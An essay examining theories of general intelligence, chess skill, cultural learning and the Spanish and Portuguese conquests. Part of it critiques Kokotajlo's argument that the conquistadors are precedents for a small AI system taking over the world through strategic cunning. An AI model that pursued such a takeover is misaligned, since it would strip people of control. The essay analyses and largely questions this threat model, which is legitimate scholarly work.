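*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposed the mutualism model, in which abilities become correlated as a child grows up because each one helps the others develop. For example, a child with a better short-term memory learns good strategies more easily, and those strategies let her use her memory more efficiently.

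They compare the mind to a lake. If we surveyed many lakes, we might find that those with clean water also tend to have more fish and more kinds of plants. We could calculate a general factor of lake quality, but biologists would look for the ways in which the water, fish and plants affect one another. The model borrows its equation from biologists who study how species interact:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\,x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

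The left side is how fast ability $i$ is growing. Its current level is $x_i$, and $a_i$ sets the speed of growth. $K_i$ is the level it would reach on its own, which depends on things like the speed and size of the relevant part of the brain. $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. The first term makes an ability grow quickly and then level off, and the second adds the help from all the other abilities.

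When growth stops, each ability equals its own limit plus what the other abilities add to it. Suppose two children, Tom and Anna, have only two abilities, and each ability adds a quarter of its final level to the other. Both children have a limit of 10 for vocabulary. Tom's limit for reasoning is also 10, while Anna's is 14. Tom ends up with 13.3 on both. Anna reaches 17.6 in reasoning and 14.4 in vocabulary, so she ends up ahead of Tom in vocabulary even though they have the same limit for it.

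The final abilities will correlate even if the limits are unrelated in the population. If the limits of two abilities vary equally, setting $M$ to about 0.256 again gives a correlation of 0.48.

Mutualism is a theory about growth, so checking some of its predictions requires testing people more than once. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a reasoning test, then retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People who started with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and people who started with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted these changes much better than a model in which *g* drove both abilities.

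That supports mutualism, but two tests on two occasions are limited evidence. A third cause could also produce the pattern. For example, a good school might give a student a large starting vocabulary and later improve their reasoning, without either ability helping the other.

### A bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's own explanation, process overlap theory, is closer to Thomson's, but they say which processes the tests share. Many different tests require what psychologists call executive processes, such as concentrating, ignoring distractions and keeping the goal in mind. These processes limit performance on nearly any test, while verbal skills matter mainly on verbal tests and spatial skills on spatial tests.

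Suppose the chance of solving a problem is the chance of staying focused multiplied by the chance of having enough skill in the subject. Jo stays focused half the time. Her verbal skill is enough for 90% of verbal problems and her spatial skill is enough for 80% of spatial problems, so she solves 45% of the verbal problems and 40% of the spatial ones. Sam has the same skills but stays focused 95% of the time, so he solves about 86% and 76%. Jo's poorer focus lowers both of her scores.

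Process-overlap theory includes several executive processes. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, strength in one can't make up for weakness in another.

If executive processes are a bottleneck, they should matter most for people who are weak in them. This fits the findings that mental tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability, and that people's worst responses on a task predict *g* better than their best ones. The idea of a bottleneck also explains why memorising words while reading sentences predicts intelligence better than simply memorising words. Its weak point, as Kovacs and Conway concede, is that psychologists still define executive processes very broadly.

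### "She succeeded because of high *g*"

Suppose a trainee pilot with a high *g* qualifies sooner than her classmates, who have flown just as many hours. Whether *g* explains this depends on which theory is right.

| Theory | What *g* is | Did she qualify sooner because of her high *g*? |
|---|---|---|
| *g* theory | A real property of her mind or brain that affects all her mental work | Yes. With a lower *g* she would have been slower at this and at most other things. |
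| Sampling | A summary of many separate abilities | Not exactly. She was quick because of the particular abilities that flying uses, and she probably has many others. |
| Mutualism | A summary of abilities that helped one another grow | Not exactly. Her present abilities made her quick, and each of them owes something to the others. |
| Process overlap | An index, like an average of her scores | No. She may have been quick because she concentrates well, which also raised her scores. |

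Kovacs and Conway say that explaining good test performance by high *g* is like explaining someone's high income and college degree by their high socioeconomic status. The status is a summary of the income and the degree, so it can't have produced them.

In *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2020) analysed DNA data for seven mental tests. More than 330,000 people took the most common one. A general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variation in the tests, but the figure ranged from 9% to 95%. Many of the same genes therefore affect different tests, as we would expect from *g* theory, but the other theories can explain this too. A gene that improves concentration would affect many tests under process overlap, and a gene that improves memory would eventually affect vocabulary under mutualism.

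*Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Fuerst, 2025) tried to compare the possibilities directly in four sets of genetic data. In the best model, *g* was partly a cause of the test scores and partly a summary of them. That may be right, but I wouldn't rely on it much until other research groups find it too.

All of these theories are consistent with the fact that some people do better than others at a wide range of mental tasks. So we can still say the pilot succeeded because of her general intelligence, if we mean a broad ability and leave open what produces it. The evidence doesn't justify the stronger claim that one thing in her brain, called *g*, was responsible.

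### Chess players

Chess is a good place to separate general ability from practice, because ratings measure skill accurately and everyone plays with the same pieces. A 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon shows how specific the skill can be. They showed a master and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, and the master put about four times as many pieces back in the right places. When the pieces were placed at random, he did no better than the beginner, so his memory for real positions came from his knowledge of chess.

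General ability still makes some difference. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of earlier studies. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The correlations with short-term memory, mental speed and general knowledge were almost the same. A correlation of 0.24 means that the better reasoner of two randomly chosen players is also the better chess player about 58% of the time.

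The correlation with fluid reasoning was 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults. It was also weaker among players with official rankings than among those without. Intelligence may help beginners most, with knowledge of the game mattering more later. Alternatively, people with little aptitude may give up, so the remaining adults differ less in ability. Studies of soldiers and employees have the same problem of restricted range.

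*Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people in overall cognitive ability. It seems more likely that able people take up chess and stick with it than that chess makes people more intelligent. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to decide who learns chess. In an experiment reported in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, one group of schoolchildren got 25 hours of chess lessons, another learned checkers, and a third carried on as usual. The groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving afterwards.

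The evidence also supports the prediction about equal practice fairly well. In *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span*, Nemanja Vaci and colleagues (2019) followed chess players through their careers. With the same amount of practice, the more intelligent players improved faster and reached a higher peak. Practice also mattered a great deal, and the researchers thought it futile to ask whether intelligence or practice was more important, because each made the other more useful.

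A chess champion probably has above-average general intelligence, and it probably helped her learn. But her knowledge of chess is a much likelier explanation for why she beat another strong player today. The same may be true of generals who have spent thirty years in the army.

### Humans and other animals

The largest claim for general intelligence is that it explains why humans dominate other animals. In *General Intelligence*, Koenigshofer (2017) says that this ability is at the root of human technology, from the wheel to quantum mechanics, and arguably the basis of civilisation.

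Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for a similar view in his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*. Humans have no claws or armour, yet they have built tanks and walked on the moon, which he attributes to their brains. He mocks the idea that intelligence is no match for a gun, since it took intelligence to invent guns. He also objects to equating intelligence with book-learning, because people also need their brains to be persuasive or charming.

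Research on *g* does not directly support this argument, because *g* describes differences among people, and the causes of those differences need not be what separates people from chimpanzees. One car may be faster than another because it has a better engine, but a car differs from a bicycle in having an engine at all. Comparisons between species are more relevant. Kaufman cites research showing that primate species with bigger brains tend to be better at learning in general.

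### Stranded explorers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to knowledge accumulated over many generations, and that individual people are not very good at surviving on their intelligence alone.

His best evidence comes from explorers who got stuck in places where other people lived comfortably. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped British ships into the Canadian Arctic to look for a sea route to Asia. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and Franklin and the 128 men still with him all died. Inuit had lived in the area for centuries. They knew how to find seals' breathing holes, make warm clothing from skins, and build snow houses. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, he learned these skills from the Inuit and did well.

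In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in Australia. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, so the explorers ate it too. But nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers did not prepare it the way the Yandruwandha did. They grew weaker despite eating plenty, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha looked after him.

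There is no reason to think that the Yandruwandha were more intelligent than Burke and Wills, or that Franklin's men were stupid. If the groups were about equally intelligent, something else must explain why the explorers died where local people survived, and inherited know-how is the obvious candidate.

The comparison is imperfect because Inuit hunters lived in small groups spread over a large area, whereas Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed in one place, which even skilled hunters might have struggled to do. The explorers also had only a few years to work out what to do, often while ill. Their failure shows that intelligence is a poor substitute for local knowledge in an emergency, but not how much a healthy group could have discovered in a century.

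### Toddlers and apes

If humans have much more general intelligence than apes, we might expect even small children to do better on all kinds of problems. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing a tool. In the social tasks, subjects had to copy a solution or work out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

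| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% correct | 74% correct |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | 59% | about 35% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but much better on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people. Children then use these skills to learn the rest of their culture's knowledge, including how to solve physical problems.

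The apes were at a disadvantage because all the experimenters were human, so only the children were reading the behaviour of their own species. The children were also near the beginning of their mental development, while many of the apes were much older. A general ability that grows over a long childhood might hardly show at two and a half. Testing older children wouldn't easily settle the matter, because they have also had more time to learn from adults.

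### Does culture need intelligence?

A defender of Yudkowsky's view can reply that building and using a culture takes intelligence. Someone had to invent the kayak, and the people who copied it had to understand enough to build one that floats. Chimpanzees have watched humans use tools for years but have not developed industry. Yudkowsky's broad definition of intelligence also covers social learning, so Herrmann's results may show which part of intelligence matters most, rather than that something other than intelligence matters most.

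Henrich argues that people can improve a technique without understanding it. If everyone copies the most successful hunter, including habits that nobody can explain, useful habits will spread. He does not deny that cultural learning depends on the brain.

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. People adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each person's last attempts were passed on to the next person. The wheels got faster along chains of five people, but the later participants understood no better than the earlier ones why some wheels were fast. This shows that a group can improve a simple device without understanding it any better, though not that a group could invent a steam engine that way.

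We could separate the two views with a case in which either intelligence or culture changed while the other stayed the same. Something close to this happened in the 1820s, when an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in a remote part of north-west Greenland. According to Henrich, the survivors lost the ability to make kayaks and bows and did not reinvent them, though they badly needed both. About forty years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make both again. The survivors presumably had brains as good as their parents', so individual intelligence was not enough to replace the lost knowledge.

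If knowledge accumulates in groups, larger groups should also have better technology, because they have more people who might invent something and are less likely to lose a skill when one person dies. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the traditional fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Population can't explain all the variation, since the Trobriand Islands had more people than Yap and fewer than half as many tools. But if technology depended only on individual intelligence, we would have no obvious reason to expect the overall pattern.

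The opposite experiment is to raise an ape in a human culture. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child. After years of teaching, she could say about four words. Speech is an unfair test because chimpanzees have poor control over their voices, and other chimpanzees later learned many more signs than Viki did words. Still, none of them acquired anything like a human child's knowledge. Access to a culture is not enough for a chimpanzee, so something about the human brain must also matter.

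Both views can therefore be right about different comparisons. Humans dominate chimpanzees partly because human brains can acquire a culture and add to it, an ability we can reasonably call intelligence. But people 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours and no cities, guns or rockets, so a difference in brains is a poor explanation of why we have these things. It is an equally poor explanation of why one human society has guns and another does not, unless independent evidence shows that their members differ in intelligence.

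## The conquests of Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean ports

In the early sixteenth century, small Spanish and Portuguese forces captured the capitals of the two largest empires in the Americas and several rich ports in Asia. The Europeans had a lot of help, and historians disagree about how much of the credit they deserve. Their victories over such large states are therefore weaker evidence for the power of intelligence than they seem.

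### Three campaigns

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba to Mexico in February 1519 with about 500 soldiers, a few cannon and just over a dozen horses. He wanted the empire of the Mexica, often called the Aztecs, who ruled much of central Mexico from the island city of Tenochtitlan. On the way he fought Tlaxcala, an independent state that hated the Mexica, and nearly lost his whole force. HistoryNet traces his eventual victory to this near-defeat, because the Tlaxcalans then became his allies.

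Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 as a guest and, by his own account, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. The next spring he rushed to the coast, where the governor of Cuba had sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, massacred Mexica nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. They fled on the night of 30 June 1520. Geeslin, a writer for Warfare History Network, estimates that about 440 Spaniards, only 20 of them mounted, and perhaps 2,000 allies remained.

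Cortés came back to Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards, thirteen boats for fighting on the lake, and an estimated 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. Smallpox had struck the city the previous autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. The city fell on 13 August, after a siege of about two and a half months.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca town of Cajamarca with 168 men in November 1532. An epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years earlier, and his son Atahualpa had just defeated a brother in a civil war. Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards with thousands of attendants, most of them unarmed, and the Spaniards ambushed the group and captured him. According to the Macmillan textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, they extorted an enormous ransom in gold, executed him in 1533 and marched on the capital, Cuzco, making alliances with local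 peoples as they went. Cuzco fell the same year, but the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's possessions in India from 1509 to 1515, wanted ports rather than an empire. In 1510 he took Goa with the help of a Hindu privateer called Timoji, lost it to the army of Bijapur within months, and retook it in November. The next year he captured Malacca, on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, with roughly 1,200 men. He gained control of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515.

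### Kokotajlo's explanation

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used these campaigns to argue that even a small AI system might take over the world. Daniel Kokotajlo studies the future of AI, and he first had to explain why the conquistadors won. His argument goes like this:

1. The Europeans had better technology, but not overwhelmingly better. Some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannon than he did.
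2. Suppose Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. They would probably not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country better than he did. Technology therefore isn't the whole explanation.
3. Innate talent can't supply the rest, because one small region is unlikely to have produced so many exceptional commanders at the same time.
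4. The missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning. The conquistadors knew whom to ally with, when they could break their word and which outrages people would tolerate.
5. They had this cunning because they had experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for generations.

In this argument, the conquistadors' advantages were a specific skill and accumulated knowledge, not higher general intelligence. Kokotajlo does say they were good at learning as they went, which is closer to general intelligence, but he doesn't compare how fast they learned with how fast the people they fought did.

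He calls his answer a non-expert guess. He reaches it by elimination, finding technology and innate talent insufficient and crediting cunning with the rest. The argument works only if no other factor could have made up the difference.

### How large was the technological lead?

The historian Matthew Restall agrees with Kokotajlo that people exaggerate the effect of Spanish technology. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he argues that guns and horses mattered less than the steel sword. In a passage quoted in the study guide SuperSummary, he explains that the sword was longer and less brittle than the obsidian blades of Mexico, and longer and sharper than the clubs and copper-tipped axes of the Andes. Restall also points out that the Mexica often fought to take captives, while the Spaniards fought to kill.

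In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), a review of Restall's book, the art historian Samuel Edgerton objects that this underrates the horse. He compares a mounted lancer to a T-34 tank. The Spaniards had only a few horses, but their opponents had none and had no effective defence against them.

The campaigns offer some support for both views, because the value of a horse depended on the ground. At Cajamarca, horsemen charged into a crowd in a walled square, and the Spaniards killed thousands without losing a man. On the causeways out of Tenochtitlan, where horses had no room to manoeuvre, the Spaniards suffered their worst defeat. During the Inca rebellion of 1536, warriors in the mountains wiped out several columns of Spanish reinforcements, partly by rolling boulders down on them.

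So the lead was large in some places and small in others. The first premise is most convincing for Albuquerque, whose opponents had steel, horses and gunpowder. But he still had an advantage at sea, because his ships could carry heavy guns and fight far from home, which let him choose when and where to attack.

### Cortés's equipment in other hands

Kokotajlo may well be right that the 500 local warriors would have failed, but they would have lacked several things besides cunning. Cortés could replace spent gunpowder and dead horses because ships kept arriving from the Caribbean. He ended the war with more Spaniards than he started with, despite losing hundreds in 1520. The local warriors would also have had no immunity to smallpox. Neighbouring cities might have been slower to join 500 Tlaxcalans, whose ambitions they already feared, than strangers who might go home.

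Cortés's 500 men wouldn't have taken Mexico by themselves. At the final siege, their Indigenous allies outnumbered the Spaniards by at least 80 to 1, by the usual estimates. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments* adds that the allies gave the Spaniards a fairly secure base, and that hundreds of thousands of other people helped by not defending the Mexica.

Restall therefore rejects the idea that a few hundred Europeans beat an empire. His book, as Publishers Weekly (2003) summarises it, presents the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples. The historian Stefan Rinke likewise treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger Mesoamerican war, according to Dyck's (2024) review of recent books on the conquest, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*.

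Local leaders often formed these alliances, which makes them weaker evidence of Cortés's cunning than if he had arranged them himself. This is why Restall now regrets having written "native allies". Tlaxcala had been fighting the Mexica for generations. Its leaders tested the Spaniards in battle, decided they were useful, and got rid of their main enemy with Spanish help. Afterwards Tlaxcala was treated better than most other towns under Spanish rule, so if we judge cunning by results, its leaders were cunning too.

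Cortés's cunning is also hard to judge because so much of the story comes from him. He had disobeyed the governor of Cuba and needed to persuade the king that he had good reasons. According to The New York Review of Books, Restall calls such accounts "mythistory" in a later book because they draw on real events but reshape them for political gain. A historian who uses the cunning described in Cortés's letters to explain his victory is relying on Cortés's own explanation.

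### Were the commanders exceptional?

Kokotajlo's third premise is weaker than it sounds. Spain and Portugal together had roughly eight million people. If one person in 100,000 had the innate talent to lead a conquest, there would have been about 80 of them, so it would not be surprising to find three in command of expeditions. The stronger objection is that innate talent explains the Spanish victory over the Inca only if it was rarer among the Inca. Their empire also had millions of people, and presumably just as large a share of gifted ones. Atahualpa had won a civil war, and his grandfather and great-grandfather had built much of the empire.

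Restall denies that the commanders were exceptional. The first of his seven myths is that the conquest was the work of a few great men. In his account, Spaniards had developed routines in the Caribbean, such as finding interpreters, recruiting local allies and taking them along to the next conquest. Cortés, for example, took about 200 native Cubans to Mexico. Dyck reports that Rinke credits Cortés with charisma and a talent for organising but considers him typical of the minor Spanish nobles who went to the Americas to make their fortunes. According to *Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, an article based on Restall's work, Cortés and Pizarro differed from other conquistadors mainly in that they ran into the most powerful empires.

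Edgerton complains that by such reasoning even Michelangelo was unexceptional, since some other artist could have painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling. But we can compare Michelangelo's work with that of painters who had the same training and similar commissions, and most people think his is better. We would need a similar comparison to show that the conquistadors were exceptional.

Restall claims that if Columbus had not reached America, another navigator would have done so within ten years. In 1500, eight years after Columbus's first voyage, the Portuguese commander Pedro Álvares Cabral landed in Brazil on his way to India. He had sailed far out into the Atlantic to catch the winds, so he might well have found the continent even if he had never heard of Columbus.

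After conquering Mexico, Cortés lost many men on a march to Honduras in the 1520s, and the colony he founded in Baja California in the 1530s failed. These results count against the idea that he had an ability that would bring success almost anywhere. They don't prove that he was an ordinary commander in Mexico, because the later expeditions were different tasks in poorer regions.

### Disease

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay, including Matthew Barnett, objected that he had neglected disease. Smallpox, measles and influenza were new to the Americas, and people there had no inherited or acquired protection. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* makes the strongest claim, that the devastation left the Aztecs and other peoples unable to defend themselves.

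Kokotajlo partly conceded, adding a note that a small force can conquer large parts of the world "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three long histories of the conquests, he withdrew the note and declared that his original claims were correct. He did this in one sentence, without explaining what in the books had changed his mind.

Smallpox can't explain Cortés's early success, because it did not reach Mexico until 1520, after he had made his alliance with Tlaxcala and entered Tenochtitlan in 1519. It did affect the later siege of Tenochtitlan, because it killed an emperor and many warriors among the defenders, while most of the Spaniards were immune, having caught it as children. It also killed rulers in towns allied to the Spaniards, and Cortés influenced the choice of their successors.

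In Peru the epidemic seems to have come before the Spanish invasion. If it killed the emperor Huayna Capac, as most historians think, it also helped to start the war between his sons, which divided the empire just before Pizarro arrived. Disease would then have helped Pizarro a great deal even if every soldier in Atahualpa's army was healthy. Some historians doubt that the epidemic was smallpox, since no written record from the time describes the symptoms.

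Both sides of the online argument discussed what would happen to a civilisation that lost 90% of its people. The population of central Mexico fell by roughly that much over the sixteenth century, but much of the loss came in epidemics after the conquest, particularly in the 1540s and 1570s. In 1521, Tenochtitlan had lost a great many people but could still defend itself for months.

Kokotajlo's claim that no epidemic helped Albuquerque is better supported. Albuquerque's victories show that Europeans could win without one, but not that Cortés could have. Albuquerque had to capture and hold a few ports that his ships could supply, whereas Cortés had to bring down an inland empire.

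### Diamond's account

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the biologist and geographer Jared Diamond asked why Pizarro came to Peru and captured Atahualpa, instead of Atahualpa going to Spain and capturing the king. The immediate causes he gave were that the Spaniards had steel weapons, horses, ocean-going ships, centralised government, writing and diseases to which they were largely immune. He then asked why they had these things and the Incas did not.

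Diamond's explanation begins with farming. Eurasia had more wild plants and large animals that people could domesticate. Crops also spread more easily there, because the continent is widest from east to west and places at the same latitude have similar seasons. More food supported denser populations, with specialists who could make weapons or keep records. People living close to each other and to their animals caught more infectious diseases, and the survivors acquired some resistance. This explanation does not depend on the Spanish having been more intelligent than the people of Peru.

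It better explains why Spain had the means to invade than why Pizarro won at Cajamarca. To explain that victory, Diamond relies partly on writing. Cortés's account of the conquest of Mexico had been published, and Diamond thinks other Spaniards used it as a handbook. The Incas had no such record and apparently knew nothing about what had happened in Mexico, so Atahualpa did not expect an ambush.

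Pizarro couldn't read. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports Restall's view that many conquistadors barely could, and that they were freebooting tradesmen rather than royal soldiers. But they could still learn what books said from people who had read them. Pizarro's useful advantage over Atahualpa was that he had heard news of Mexico, and sailors spread much of it by word of mouth. This supports Kokotajlo's premise about experience better than it supports any claim about the value of literacy.

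Alan Covey, one of the historians in Dyck's review, gives technology and disease less weight than Diamond does. He cites Incas who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The Incas could evidently learn, but their biggest problem in 1532 may have been that they had almost no time to do so.

### Sharman and the Portuguese

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues against a different explanation, the "military revolution" thesis. On this view, constant wars in Europe produced better guns, tactics and armies, which Europeans then used to conquer the rest of the world. The entry *The Military Revolution and European Expansion* is typical, crediting Europeans with a significant military advantage over nearly everyone they met.

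In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman replies that the defining features of the military revolution in Europe were missing from the expeditions overseas. European kings fought one another with large drilled armies, while Cortés and Pizarro led small private bands. Sharman thinks Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution because they found local allies and, above all, deferred to powerful states they could not have beaten.

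Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) develops this argument. The Asian Review of Books' review of it explains that until well into the eighteenth century, Europeans outside the Americas held at most some coastal ports, often only because the local ruler allowed it. In North Africa, where Portugal and the Habsburgs did send big armies, they spent huge sums and lost. Sharman treats the Americas as a special case, and according to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, he considers disease more decisive there than military superiority.

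Deference explains how the Portuguese stayed in Asia better than it explains how Albuquerque got his ports, since he took Goa and Malacca by assault. His small force benefited because Bijapur and its neighbours on the mainland cared more about land and the taxes from it than about the sea, and were busy fighting one another. Albuquerque offered Bijapur's rival, the empire of Vijayanagara, access to the warhorses that came through Goa.

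Albuquerque's achievement also looks smaller in Sharman's account. Kokotajlo groups him with men who conquered three separate empires, but Bijapur lost a port and remained a major power for more than 150 years. The Portuguese also lost to the Chinese navy in 1521 and 1522.

### Were there few failures?

Kokotajlo considers the objection that he selected only the successes. He replies that the victories were not rare exceptions among many defeats. The Aztec and Inca states were the largest in the Americas, and both fell, while there was only one Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to try to control.

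Spanish expeditions to what is now the south-eastern United States, all of which the Spaniards called Florida, went very badly:

| Leader | Force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Juan Ponce de León, 1521 | About 200 | Calusa warriors drove him off, and he died of his wound in Cuba |
| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, 1526 | About 600 | He died within months, and about 150 survivors gave up the colony |
| Pánfilo de Narváez, 1528 | About 300 on the march inland | Four survivors reached Spanish Mexico eight years later |
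| Hernando de Soto, 1539–43 | About 600 | He died by the Mississippi, and about half his men reached Mexico |

De Soto's failure in Florida is the most informative case because it suggests that technology and experience were not enough. He had commanded horsemen at Cajamarca and was among the first Spaniards to speak with Atahualpa. He went to Florida with over 200 horses and more than three times as many men as Pizarro had at Cajamarca, and he used the familiar method of seizing chiefs as hostages. But he found no empire there, so taking a chief hostage gave him power over only one chiefdom, and he had to start again with the next. There was also no gold to attract reinforcements.

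The Spaniards failed elsewhere too. Alvarado, Cortés's former deputy, invaded the northern Inca lands in 1534, lost many people to the cold in the Andes, and found that another conquistador had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, started a colony in Venezuela in 1528, but it lasted less than thirty years. Hennessy, a historian of the Caribbean, notes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic and jungle peoples remained unconquered for centuries.

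Albuquerque also suffered defeats. In January 1510 he joined an attack on Calicut, the most powerful trading city on India's south-west coast. The Portuguese broke into the ruler's palace and began looting, but the defenders counter-attacked. They killed Fernando Coutinho, who had insisted on the assault, and badly wounded Albuquerque. In 1513 he tried to storm Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, but his men crowded on to the scaling ladders, which broke, and he had to withdraw. Without Aden he could not close the Red Sea to Muslim traders, which had been one of his plan's main aims, although Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513.

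Albuquerque did better at Calicut by other means. The city's ruler died in 1513, and his successor let the Portuguese build a fort. Albuquerque boasted to his king that he had urged the successor to use poison. If true, this is a good example of the cunning Kokotajlo has in mind.

Some of the failures also support Kokotajlo's view of experience, because in those cases the other side had it. In Chile in 1553, Mapuche warriors defeated and killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. Their leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and knew how Spaniards fought and how to handle their horses. In Virginia, Paquiquineo, who had spent years among the Spaniards, guided a small mission to his homeland in 1570 and then led a revolt that killed all but one member of the mission. The missionaries had no soldiers, so this was a much easier victory than Lautaro's.

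Kokotajlo is right that Spain did not try and fail to conquer a third great American empire. But two empires are a very small sample, and the same sort of men with the same equipment often lost on the other expeditions.

### The rival explanations side by side

| Possible cause | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better equipment | Yes, especially steel, horses and boats on the lake | Yes, especially steel and horses | Mainly at sea |
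| Local allies | At least tens of thousands at the siege | Hardly any at Cajamarca, many later | Yes, on a smaller scale |
| Divided opponents | Yes, many cities resented the Mexica | Yes, after a civil war | Yes, rival ports and kingdoms |
| Epidemic | Yes, from 1520 | Probably, before he arrived | No |
| Capture of the ruler | Yes, by Cortés's account | Yes | No |
| Experience of similar campaigns | Yes, in the Caribbean | Yes, in the Caribbean and Panama | Yes, in Morocco and India |
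| Reinforcements by sea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Luck | The force sent to arrest him joined him | He arrived just after the civil war | Bijapur's ruler died in 1510 and left a boy as heir |
| Higher general intelligence than the opponents | No independent evidence | No independent evidence | No independent evidence |

In all three conquests, the invaders had better equipment, divided opponents, local allies, experience and reinforcements, so we can't tell from the victories alone how much each factor contributed. The defeats help a little. De Soto had equipment and experience but no large body of allies and no empire to take over. His failure suggests that the political situation mattered at least as much as anything the Spaniards brought with them.

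Intelligence may still have made a difference. Cortés had to see that he could use the hostility between Tlaxcala and the Mexica, and a less intelligent man might have missed this. But several other explanations account for much of the outcome, and we know of no evidence apart from the conquests themselves that Cortés was more intelligent than Moctezuma. The claim that intelligence explains his success therefore fails two of the four conditions for such an explanation.

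### From conquests to the intelligence of peoples

Some writers have gone much further, concluding that Europeans conquered other peoples because Europeans in general were more intelligent. The story that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods seemed to support this. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend points out that Francisco López de Gómara was one of the first people to put the story in print, in 1552. He had been Cortés's chaplain and had never been to the Americas.

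The Victorian scientist Francis Galton gave this kind of inference a statistical form in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). To show that ability runs in families, he measured it by reputation. He counted a man as eminent if his achievements and the way people remembered him placed him in roughly the top 1 in 4,000. In a chapter on "the comparative worth of different races", he applied the same method to whole peoples.

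Galton admired the ancient Athenians most. He listed fourteen illustrious men born in Attica between 530 and 430 BC, including Pericles, Socrates and Sophocles, and estimated that about 45,000 free men born there in that century had lived to the age of fifty, or about 3,200 for each illustrious man. He thought the proportion of illustrious men was far higher than in Victorian Britain, and concluded that the average Athenian must have been nearly two grades abler than the average Englishman, on a scale that divided the range of ability into equal steps. He placed Africans about two grades below the English, partly because white travellers seldom reported meeting an African chief whom they considered the better man.

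Inferring ability from achievements is circular if we then use the ability to explain the achievements. Galton's list includes Miltiades and Themistocles, who are famous mainly for defeating the Persians at Marathon and Salamis. If we use Galton's estimate of Athenian ability to explain why Athens beat Persia, we are treating the victories as evidence of the ability that is supposed to explain them. The travellers' reports are no better as evidence, since the travellers were judging their own superiority.

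Galton saw that opportunity might explain eminence, and he tried to rule it out. Popes used to adopt nephews and other relatives and give them every social advantage, and he argued that these men became eminent less often than the sons of eminent men did. But even if he was right, he was comparing people within one society. His comparison doesn't show how many great sculptors Athens would have produced without its quarries, silver mines and tribute from other cities.

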